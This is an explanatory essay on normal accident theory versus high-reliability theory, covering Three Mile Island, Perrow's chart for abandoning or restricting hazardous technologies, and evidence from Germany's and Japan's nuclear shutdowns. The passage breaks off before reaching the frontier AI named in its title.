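# What normal accident theory and high-reliability theory recommend for dangerous technologies, and for frontier AI

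## What are the two schools, and what do they disagree about?

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are two bodies of research on why hazardous technologies fail and whether organisations can run them safely. The American sociologist Charles Perrow founded normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together, however hard their owners and operators try to prevent them. High-reliability theory began a few years later at the University of California, Berkeley, where a small group of researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous technology year after year with very few failures. Both schools based their ideas on reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and warships, not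 on AI.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so without feedwater the pressure in the reactor's cooling system began to rise. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. But a core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and the emergency pumps that started up to help remove it were pumping against closed valves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported a week later, in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), that both emergency feedwater lines had been out of service when the accident began. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody in the control room found the problem for eight minutes.

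A relief valve had meanwhile opened to let off pressure, as designed. It should have closed after about thirteen seconds, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured the water level over the core, so the staff inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system. That tank was filling up because steam forming in the core pushed water into it, so the reactor seemed to have too much water when it was running dry. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and over half of the core melted.

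Perrow counted four failures here: the feedwater fault, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four happened within the first thirteen seconds, according to a university course review of his book *Normal Accidents*. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), adds that three of them had happened before, and that the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone.

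The combination of failures defeated the crew, and Perrow's two main concepts describe the conditions for such combinations. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. For example, the pressurizer filled because the core was emptying. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown halfway along visibly stops the work behind it. The difference is one of degree. In the second edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) stresses that even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions, with a small number of complex ones.

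Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a failure in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to intervene. Steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and any backup must already be in place because nobody will have time to improvise one. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) reports that the plant's type of steam generator could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other manufacturers' designs allowed fifteen or thirty.

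A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. If part of it gives way, the rest may follow at once, but the reason is clear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. When a system has both properties, Perrow expects normal accidents (he also calls them system accidents), in which several failures interact in ways nobody foresaw and spread despite everyone's efforts at safety. He calls them normal in the sense that dying is normal for people, although each person dies only once, so the word does not mean frequent.

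Three Mile Island fits the definition less neatly than its place in the theory suggests, because some people had foreseen much of what happened. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. The memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. A second engineer, at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently described the same sequence in writing.

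Perrow tells this story himself, and he had an answer. American utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and people could tell only in hindsight which one mattered. Operators who had read the memo would still have needed to recognise which kind of accident they were in. The new instructions issued after the accident were dangerous when a crew at another plant followed them, and the industry moved back towards the old ones. This is a persuasive defence of the operators, but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own staff had identified the valve, the mistake and the remedy. Someone who thinks organisations can learn to catch such warnings will read the story as an example of an organisation that had not learned to do so.

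### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley took up that possibility, and the organisational theorist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that their work began in the mid-1980s, out of concern about catastrophes that seemed to come from the way organisations worked, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Perrow's book was already in print, and Weick later recalled that it "encouraged counterpoint".

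Most research on accidents starts from a failure and works backwards, but the Berkeley group studied organisations that had many opportunities to fail and had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California, and opened the project with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. Such organisations cannot learn by trial and error, because a single error could be catastrophic. The group came to call them high-reliability organisations, meaning that they run a hazardous system for long periods with very few serious failures.

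The group acknowledged that the existence of these organisations was a puzzle. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a 1998 reprint of their 1987 article on carrier flight operations, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts granted that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed as well grounded in experience as in theory. Yet they wrote that the performance they saw on the flight deck "strongly challenges" the theoretical understanding of such organisations. La Porte and Paula Consolini put the puzzle into the title of a 1991 article. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises their argument that some organisations with complex and tightly coupled technology are far more reliable than organisation theory allows.

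The two schools therefore disagree about whether organisation and culture can keep normal accidents rare enough. High-reliability researchers think that in some cases they can. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, says they make the plausible assumption that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", not that people behave perfectly. Perrow thinks there is a limit that good management cannot remove, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. A complex system needs authority at the bottom, because only the people next to a small, strange failure have any chance of understanding it. He doubted that an organisation could do both. The Berkeley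 group reported that the organisations it studied did, by following a hierarchy in routine work and deferring to whoever had the expertise when the pace rose.

The evidence does not cleanly settle the disagreement. Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research has studied organisations chosen for their success, which makes it hard to tell what they do differently from unsuccessful ones. She also notes that the group studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, rather than the whole ship or the whole Navy. Both schools can claim air traffic control. The Berkeley researchers counted it among their reliable organisations. Perrow agreed that it had become safe, but he credited better organisation and technical fixes that had made the system less complex and less tightly coupled. On his account it had left the dangerous category, so its record is weak evidence about the systems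 that remain there. Diablo Canyon is harder for him to explain this way, since nuclear plants are his standard example of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's position has its own weakness, because a long run without accidents can hardly refute a claim that accidents are inevitable but rare. His claim was bolder at first. In the 1981 article, he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants over the next five years. In the later book, he says that system accidents are uncommon, "even rare".

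### Will it happen, how bad could it be, and should the technology exist?

Arguments about dangerous technology often run these questions together, and much of the apparent quarrel between the schools comes from doing so.

The chance of an accident depends on how many plants are running and for how long, as well as on how good each plant is. Suppose a hundred plants each run for forty years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in any year. If the chances are independent and stay constant, the probability of at least one accident somewhere is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98 per cent. If excellent management cuts the yearly chance at every plant to one in ten thousand, the probability falls to about 33 per cent. A high-reliability researcher can fairly call that a great success, while a follower of Perrow can fairly reply, from the same numbers, that the accident will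 still come over a few more decades or with a few hundred more plants.

A system's complexity and coupling do not determine how much harm it could do if it failed badly, including harm to bystanders and future generations. Perrow calls this scale of harm catastrophic potential. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor, but the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about one millirem, compared with six for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health. An encyclopedia entry on *Normal Accidents* describes how an oil rig, a mine and the lake above it, Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, interacted in ways that none of the operators understood. The lake drained in seven hours, but nobody died.

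Conversely, the gas release at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet Perrow does not class it as a normal accident. He attributes it to large, avoidable mistakes. He also thinks catastrophes are harder to produce than accidents because they require many conditions to coincide. At Bhopal, there was a large quantity of poison, the wind blew the wrong way, and people lived nearby in flimsy houses, with no warning and little help from the plant. He cites a US government count of seventeen releases in America over twenty years that had the same potential as Bhopal, none of which met the other conditions. This could mean that such catastrophes are unlikely, or that America was lucky. It would offer no reassurance about a technology whose worst failure needs fewer coincidences.

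Answering either of those questions does not settle whether a technology should exist. The argument "accidents are inevitable, so abandon it" needs further premises. One is that at least some of the inevitable accidents could be worse than society ought to accept. Another is that doing without the technology, or replacing it, would be better than keeping it. Someone who grants both must still rule out less drastic remedies. Perrow's alternatives to abandonment include cutting a system back sharply and redesigning it to be more linear and less tightly coupled.

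Perrow did not reject a technology just because its accidents were inevitable. He believed that some airline crashes are inherent in air travel and will keep happening, but he did not propose grounding the airlines, because he thought flying was about as safe as anything risky can be. Large dams are linear systems, so their failures are not normal accidents in his sense, but they can be deadly. Perrow recalls that even a small industrial dam destroyed the whole community of Buffalo Creek in West Virginia in 1972. In the 1981 article, he argued against huge dams because of their potential harm and the alternatives to them, not their complexity. He thought that letting thinly settled flood plains flood from time to time was cheaper and less dangerous than building huge dams above crowded ones.

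Perrow initially defended the premise about alternatives less carefully than his other premises. "There are always alternatives to systems with catastrophic potential," he wrote in the same article, noting that nuclear power supplied about twelve per cent of American electricity while more than twice that amount of non-nuclear capacity stood idle outside peak hours. Those figures show that the country could have met its electricity demand without nuclear power, but not what the switch would have cost or whom it would have harmed. Much of the standby plant would have burned coal, oil or gas. As the course review notes, Perrow's definition of a high-risk system leaves out the main damage from fossil fuels, because it is spread thinly and comes from normal operation. He later made the cost of alternatives an explicit part of his method for deciding which technologies to give up.

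## How did Perrow decide which technologies to abandon?

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow judged each technology on two counts and plotted the results on a chart. The horizontal axis shows what he called net catastrophic potential. It covers the harm a technology could do through system accidents and also through component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the damage spreads along a path the designers had anticipated. The vertical axis shows the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would lose by doing without the technology or replacing it. Perrow then drew curves that divide the chart into three regions. The course review lists them with his examples:

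| Verdict | Position on the chart | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Next to that corner: somewhat less risky, or costlier to replace | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

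Perrow recommended giving up both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He scored the potential for catastrophe and weighed costs, though he admitted that his weighing of costs was "impressionistic". A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* cites his recommendation and quotes the passage in which he scores the potential for catastrophe.

### How he scored each technology

Perrow sorted the possible victims of an accident into four groups. First-party victims work at the site. Second-party victims, such as a ship's passengers, use the system without controlling it. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. Perrow argued that the number of people at risk grows from the first group to the fourth, while their compensation and knowledge of the danger decrease.

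He left first-party victims out of the chart. He counted more than 100 deaths among passengers as a catastrophe, and said that a threshold of 200 would not have changed the analysis. He gave the highest scores to nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from unrelated species). Chemical plants and ships with toxic or explosive cargoes scored well below these, because he expected their accidents to kill hundreds of outsiders rather than thousands or millions.

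Perrow tolerated mining partly because he left out the danger to workers. Mines kill miners, but they seldom kill anyone else. He also considered mines fairly loosely coupled, since a crew can usually close off a damaged area and carry on elsewhere.

He put air traffic control in the same region because aviation partly corrects itself. Airlines lose money when their planes crash, and pilots report their own mistakes. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a blog's transcription of extracts from the second edition, includes his account of how the reporting began. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and the controllers' messages. United Airlines' reporting programme had already warned its own pilots of the hazard, but TWA had no such programme. In 1975 the government set up a national reporting system under NASA rather than the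 aviation regulator, and promised immunity to those who reported, except in extreme cases. The system soon received over 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted the same kind of system for nuclear power and shipping.

Shipping had few such pressures towards safety. In one of Perrow's examples, the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker bound for a terminal in Wales, took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the tide would have delayed him by five days. He met fishing boats while travelling at full speed, turned too late and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow thought that better equipment had mostly encouraged owners to run ships harder, but he also thought that safe ship designs and controls on the industry could almost eliminate oil spills. He chose to restrict marine transport because society could hardly do without it and could, with considerable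 effort, make some of it much safer.

He recommended restricting DNA research for a different reason. He feared that a new organism could affect an ecosystem in ways that scientists would not understand or easily trace to the source. But the work also promised large benefits, and bacteria were already producing human growth hormone. He therefore accepted some risk, as biologists had done when they resumed experiments after a voluntary moratorium in the 1970s. American investors objected that strict safety rules would lose them the race with Japan. Perrow gave little weight to a company's lost profits unless the public lost something too, and he answered that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from Japanese or American firms.

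### Nuclear weapons

Part of Perrow's evidence about nuclear weapons came from false alarms. On 9 November 1979 monitors in Colorado, the Pentagon and Honolulu showed a massive Soviet attack, and the military put a thousand missiles on low-level alert. Perrow also describes two alarms, three days apart, that engineers traced to a 46-cent chip. The warning centre constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed the zero to a two. Officers there had no monitor showing what their equipment was sending, much as the crew at Three Mile Island could see only the command to the relief valve. But satellites and radar showed no missiles, and officers dismissed the second alarm in under three minutes. The episode supports Perrow's claim that complex systems contain hidden interactions, but independent checks stopped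 the error from spreading.

Perrow's chart rates nuclear weapons but gives no route to disarmament, and a country cannot abolish other countries' warheads the way it can close its own reactors. He mentions unilateral nuclear disarmament in the same chapter, in a list of proposals from liberals and leftists that also includes guaranteed incomes and heroin maintenance programmes. He calls disarmament a risky venture that might reduce nuclear accidents and help the economy. But he gave the list to show that people who urged the public to accept technological risks would not take social or political risks that threatened their own power.

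The cost of alternatives also depends on whether states disarm together. If all nuclear states disarmed, each would face fewer threats, but a state that disarmed alone would still face armed rivals. Perrow's verdict is therefore easier to defend as a goal for an international agreement than as advice to a single state.

### Why he would not leave the decision to risk assessors

Formal risk assessment was the obvious alternative to Perrow's chart. An assessor estimates how likely each kind of harm is and how many people it would kill, then compares the expected losses with the benefits, often in money. Perrow distrusted the estimates. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, an official study, the Rasmussen report, used this method and found core melts virtually impossible. The course review adds a later case, the space shuttle programme, where managers put the risk of catastrophe at about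 one in 100,000 per flight or lower, while engineers closer to the hardware put it at about one in 100 or 200.

His main objection would hold even if the estimates were accurate. An assessor who counts only deaths will treat fifty traffic deaths across a state over a holiday weekend as equal to a disaster that kills fifty people in a town of a hundred, even though only the disaster destroys a community.

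Counting deaths also conceals who bears the risk and who profits from it. Perrow quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's observation that a project designed solely to redistribute wealth would show only costs in a cost-benefit analysis, because total wealth would not rise. Assessors did distinguish voluntary risks, such as skiing, from involuntary ones, but Perrow thought they had missed two further distinctions. One is between risks that people accept for their own pleasure and risks that a firm imposes on them for profit. The other is between active risks, over which people have some control, and passive ones. Driving to work is an active risk, though most people have little choice about it, while flying on holiday is a passive risk, though people choose to do it. He thought that markets could deal with active risks, though imperfectly, and that passive risks required government to step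 in.

Perrow also defended the public's fear of nuclear power against experts who called it irrational. If experts say that a serious accident will happen once in three hundred years and one happens early on, people may reasonably wonder whether it is the first of many. Illustrative arithmetic supports this. The chance of an accident in the first ten years is about 3 per cent if the true rate is one in three hundred years, and about 65 per cent if it is one in ten years. Someone who began 95 per cent confident in the lower rate and 5 per cent in the higher one should be almost evenly divided between them after an accident within ten years. Perrow claimed only that the public's conclusion was reasonable, not that it was correct.

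His other evidence came from surveys by the company Decision Research and a group at Clark University, which asked experts and members of the public to rate thirty activities on characteristics such as how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded their risks were. Experts and the public agreed on these characteristics but disagreed about which activities were riskiest overall. The experts mostly followed the death statistics, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. The best predictor of perceived risk was what the researchers called "dread risk", a combination of features including lack of control, potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of harm.

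Perrow took this as a sign that ordinary people were responding to the features that make system accidents dangerous. The surveys support him only in part, because they show that people care about more than the number of deaths, but not that people can judge how likely a catastrophe is. Potential for catastrophe was also one component of dread risk, so it is not surprising that the dreaded technologies had that potential.

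Perrow went further and argued that society should avoid a technology that frightens people even if their fear is mistaken, because the fear is real. Fear is a harm that an assessor should count, but if mistaken fear were enough to rule out a technology, people could lose a safe and useful one because of a rumour. His points about scattered deaths and unequal burdens are stronger, though an assessor could address them by giving extra weight to deaths that destroy a community and to deaths among people who receive no benefit. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and Perrow did not want technical experts to make that choice alone. He described an expert as someone who solves problems faster and better than others but runs a higher risk of posing the wrong problem. Someone who is good at counting will compare coal and nuclear power by deaths per megawatt to date, while Perrow asked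 what could happen to whole communities and to land that might stay contaminated for generations.

### From the scores to the verdict on nuclear power

Perrow began with the potential for system accidents. He thought nuclear plants were interactively complex and tightly coupled, and Three Mile Island had shown that several failures could together defeat the safety systems. Hydrogen exploded inside the containment building 33 hours into the accident, and the pressure reached half of what the building was designed to withstand. The builders had made it unusually strong because an airport was nearby.

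Component failures add to the score. Perrow estimated that about 10 per cent of the roughly 3,000 event reports that American nuclear plants filed each year described accidents, and the rest described minor incidents. He classed 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents as system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, which is hard to reconcile with his description of them as rare. The number is so high because he counted any accident that damaged a whole subsystem, such as the secondary cooling system. Almost none of these accidents hurt anyone, and as far as anyone knew, no accident at an American nuclear plant had harmed people outside it.

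He did not find this record reassuring, because the industry had too little experience with its largest reactors to show that they were safe. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of operation, but fewer than 35 of those came from reactors of that size. Even if each large reactor had an 8 per cent chance of a disastrous release every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years.

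Perrow did not expect better management to lower the score enough. He granted that training, quality control and experienced designers would make system accidents less frequent, but not end them. The remaining option was to run plants through a highly centralised, authoritarian organisation, which he thought might do harm of its own. He remarked that at some point the harm of extracting obedience outweighs the benefits of organised activity. Such an organisation would also leave the crew without the freedom to respond to a failure nobody had planned for.

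He then considered the cost of alternatives. He argued that society did not have to get power from nuclear fission and could turn to solar power or safe coal-fired plants. He conceded that abandoning nuclear power would cause "serious" economic disruption, but thought this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. He placed nuclear power among the technologies to abandon because he judged its potential for catastrophe very high and its alternatives affordable.

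The last step is the weakest, because the verdict depends on Perrow's treatment of the economic consequences, which the 1985 review calls "vague and superficial". DNA research was also in his top group for catastrophic potential, yet he recommended only restricting it, because he thought society would lose more by giving it up. If nuclear power had seemed equally hard to replace, the same reasoning would have led him to recommend restricting it too. A country with plenty of coal and one with none might therefore reach different verdicts on identical reactors. The same country might also change its verdict over time, as Germany did when it set out to close its plants.

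Perrow also made the alternatives look better than they were by leaving everyday pollution out of the catastrophe scores. Having done so, he should have counted the deaths from coal smoke against replacing nuclear power with coal, but he mentioned pollution only briefly, among the costs that firms pass on to the public. This matters more than his lack of precise figures because the people killed by coal smoke are mostly bystanders, who are among the victims he said he cared about most.

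### Testing the method on chemical plants

About half a year after the book came out, the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people. Perrow had scored chemical plants on the expectation that accidents would kill hundreds of outsiders. That estimate was in line with past accidents, since the deadliest chemical plant explosion he knew of had killed 550 people in Germany in 1921. But he had criticised risk assessors for relying on the past, and had defined the problem "as one of potential consequences, not observed ones". By that standard, a plant that stored tons of poison beside a crowded town should have had a higher score in 1984.

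A higher score would not necessarily have changed the verdict on chemical plants, because they make many things that would be hard to replace, and a high cost of alternatives can keep a technology out of the chart's "abandon" corner. The chart has no units, so nobody can say how many more expected deaths would have moved chemical plants from "tolerate" to "restrict". Two people could accept every fact Perrow gave about an industry and still put it in different categories, because they drew the curve in different places.

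The chart also has no axis for probability. Perrow included both the chance of an accident and the number of people it could kill in net catastrophic potential. Suppose one technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. Each would kill one person a year on average. Perrow had good reasons to treat the second as worse. But he had no explicit way to determine how far it should move on the chart if engineers made its catastrophe a thousand times less likely.

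Leaving probability out might be reasonable if nobody could estimate it, but the NRC did so in 1985, when it put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005 at 50 per cent or more. No American plant had had one by then. This outcome is consistent with a 50 per cent chance and with a much smaller one, so it lends some support to Perrow's distrust of such numbers. Still, anyone deciding whether to close a reactor would want to know whether the chance was nearer to 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and a rough estimate with its uncertainty stated would help them more than the reactor's position on his chart.

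### Could engineers redesign the system instead?

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of engineered systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues with Dulac and other colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow classified whole industries when he should have examined particular designs. For example, he classed space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they report that spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They suggest that American nuclear plants misled him, because the country had historically mandated one basic design and the plants therefore resembled one another. Engineers cannot change some properties of nuclear reactions, but they decide much of how the plant around them works.

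In a footnote to his earlier chart of complexity and coupling, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' positions from how often they had accidents. If so, the theory would partly assume what it claims to explain. The problem carries over to his policy chart, whose scores include the potential for system accidents.

Leveson's group also points out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, although Perrow's theory puts such weapons among the systems most prone to accidents. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the yearly chance of an accidental detonation were one in a hundred, which most people would consider far too high, sixty years would pass without one about 55 per cent of the time.

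In a companion paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson dispute Perrow's view that efforts to make such systems safer only add to their complexity. They agree that backup devices can do this. In 1966, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that a safety committee had insisted on adding broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they say Perrow considered no engineering remedy except backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or separate components so that a failure in one cannot reach the next, as some modular designs do. And they can limit damage without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

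They are right about the remedies but unfair to Perrow, who did consider redesign. In the closing lines of *Normal Accidents*, he called for some systems to be redesigned "regardless of short-run costs", listing redesign alongside abandonment and regulation. In *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled. The jet engine, for example, is simpler in his sense than the piston engine it replaced. He also allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

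His optimism about redesign had limits. Engineers often choose complex, tightly coupled designs because they are efficient. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another. Simple designs can also become complex over time. In the afterword to the second edition, Perrow discusses a study of refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest, at about 70 years. Their owners had been adding and linking processes for longer than anyone working there could remember. A regulator who approved such a plant when it opened would later have been responsible for a very different one.

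Reactors also face a physical limit, because a plant of any design must keep removing a great deal of heat from the core for several days after shutdown. Perrow accepted that engineers could build somewhat safer reactors, especially since the main American types were enlarged versions of compact submarine reactors, but he did not believe they could build one immune to system accidents. A reactor could still be much safer without being immune, because the time a crew has to deal with the heat depends on the design. The steam generators at Three Mile Island dried out quickly, and a slower design could give a crew time to find a problem like the two closed valves there.

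Dulac and colleagues think that simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often less efficiently. Someone must then decide how much efficiency to give up for safety. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because they are partly moral and political, and Dulac and colleagues borrow his term. Engineers can estimate what each design would cost and what it would prevent, but they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Perrow agreed that experts should not settle it, and his main example was a choice the American power industry had already made. He wrote that Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving but far less efficient, while American companies had enlarged a small naval reactor to an unsafe size for economies of scale.

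## What happened when societies abandoned or restricted a dangerous technology?

Germany closed all its nuclear power plants between 2011 and 2023. In the 1970s, molecular biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them under strict rules. These decisions match Perrow's recommendations to abandon nuclear power and restrict DNA research, but neither came from his advice. The DNA rules appeared eight years before *Normal Accidents*, and the German decision grew out of a long protest movement and a disaster in Japan. Both cases still help test his recommendations, because people can compare each decision's downsides with what it was meant to prevent.

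### Germany closes its reactors

Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government let the plants run longer in 2010, then reversed itself after the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. On 30 June that year, parliament approved a plan to shut eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022, according to *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025). The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

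Two panels advised Merkel in 2011. The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of technical experts, reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and the sociologist Ulrich Beck, nevertheless recommended closing the plants within a decade, partly because Germany could replace them with less dangerous sources of power. Much like Perrow, the commission considered the worst that could happen and the cost of alternatives, and it did not leave the question to engineers.

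Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated that closing more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. They used hourly records of power plant output and a machine-learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the closed reactors had kept operating. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output.

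The published range is lower than the $12.2 billion a year estimated in the working paper, which drew most of the press coverage. Of that estimate, $8.7 billion came from a rise of about 12 per cent in local air pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year also comes from the working paper. Dividing the pollution cost by the deaths gives about $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value that economists put on a life, though someone who rejected any such value would still have to weigh the deaths.

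### Would Germany have built the wind turbines anyway?

Supporters of the exit point out that renewable power grew quickly enough to replace the reactors. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, new wind, solar and hydroelectric power more than filled the gap between 2011 and 2017, but it would have displaced fossil fuels if the reactors had kept running. The economists' working paper estimated that Germany would then have burned a third less coal and 25 per cent less gas for electricity.

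This comparison assumes that Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* disputes this, arguing that the exit greatly sped up investment in renewables, which lowered their cost and helped them spread around the world. If that is right, the economists counted the harm from the coal that Germany kept burning because of the exit, but left out the benefit of the extra renewables. That benefit is hard to estimate, because Germany was already subsidising renewables generously before 2011 and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

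Loiacono and her co-authors instead compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power. They chose the weights so that its emissions tracked Germany's before 2011. Czechia made up about half of it and the Netherlands almost a third. After 2011, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels per person rose above those of the synthetic Germany, mainly because Germany burned more coal. The gap narrowed from 2017 and had almost disappeared by 2023, which they attribute to the growth of renewables. They ran the same analysis on each of the other countries as if it had closed its reactors in 2011, and none diverged from its synthetic version as sharply as Germany did.

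This method accounts for renewables that Germany would not otherwise have built, but it assumes that the German exit did not affect emissions in the comparison countries. Jarvis and his colleagues found that Germany imported more electricity, and its neighbours may have burned more fuel to supply it. That would raise the emissions of the synthetic Germany and make the real one look better by comparison. The result for 2021 also depends on one comparison country, Czechia. When Loiacono's group left it out, a noticeable gap remained.

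Even if the gap did close, people had already breathed the pollution from the years before it closed. Loiacono's group concludes that a country planning a nuclear exit should have enough low-carbon power ready before it closes the reactors. Germany could also have closed its coal plants first. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal probably did more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have after it stopped using fossil fuels. This is a fair point about the long run, but governments decide which plants to close while both kinds are still running.

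Estimates of the damage vary widely with what people assume replaced the reactors. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 early deaths, assuming that until 2023 coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost output and gas the rest. That assumption leaves out the imports that Jarvis and his colleagues found, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate. The economists' estimate is more credible because they worked out which plants increased their output.

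### Was avoiding an accident worth the price?

Jarvis and his co-authors concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the chance or cost of a nuclear accident considerably to think the exit worthwhile. If an accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the 21.5 trillion yen that the Japanese government estimated for Fukushima in 2016, then spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year to avoid one would be justified only if the eleven reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2019 had a 1.5 to 4 per cent chance of an accident every year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of an accident at one of the eleven reactors would have been about 0.15 per cent a year. By this rough calculation, an accident would have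 to be at least ten times as likely or as costly to justify the exit.

But if the accident would cost €2 trillion, a yearly chance of 0.15 to 0.4 per cent would be enough, and the lower figure matches the historical rate. An accident upwind of a large city might cost that much, but none has happened, so the estimate would be mostly guesswork. The historical rate is also a poor guide to German reactors, which differed from the one at Chernobyl and did not face tsunamis. These uncertainties do not favour either side, but they mean that the case for the exit depends on accidents much worse than Fukushima. People who think such accidents are possible can accept the economists' figures and still disagree with their conclusion.

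Perrow would have objected to the test itself, since it treats a destroyed region as the sum of its financial losses. *German energy transition* similarly describes Germany's nuclear exit as a question of how much risk people are willing to bear, and notes that no liability insurance had provided for accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima. German law required nuclear operators to have €2.5 billion available for compensation, which would have covered about 1 per cent of the cost of the accident in the example. The public would have borne most of the rest. According to the same article, 82 per cent of Germans supported the exit together with more renewable power after Fukushima.

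But coal smoke also kills bystanders, so Perrow's concern for them is a reason both for and against closing the reactors. His preference for avoiding concentrated disasters favours closure, but it would have to outweigh hundreds of scattered deaths a year.

Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close reactors than it might seem, because the fuel they have already used stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Germany had not chosen a permanent site for its waste when its last reactors closed. Closing them avoided only the additional waste they would have produced by running for longer.

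### Higher electricity prices in Japan

Japan's nuclear shutdown also killed people by raising electricity prices, according to *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, and utilities were burning imported fossil fuels instead. The paper reports that electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, which allowed the economists to separate the effect of prices from other changes in Japan at the time.

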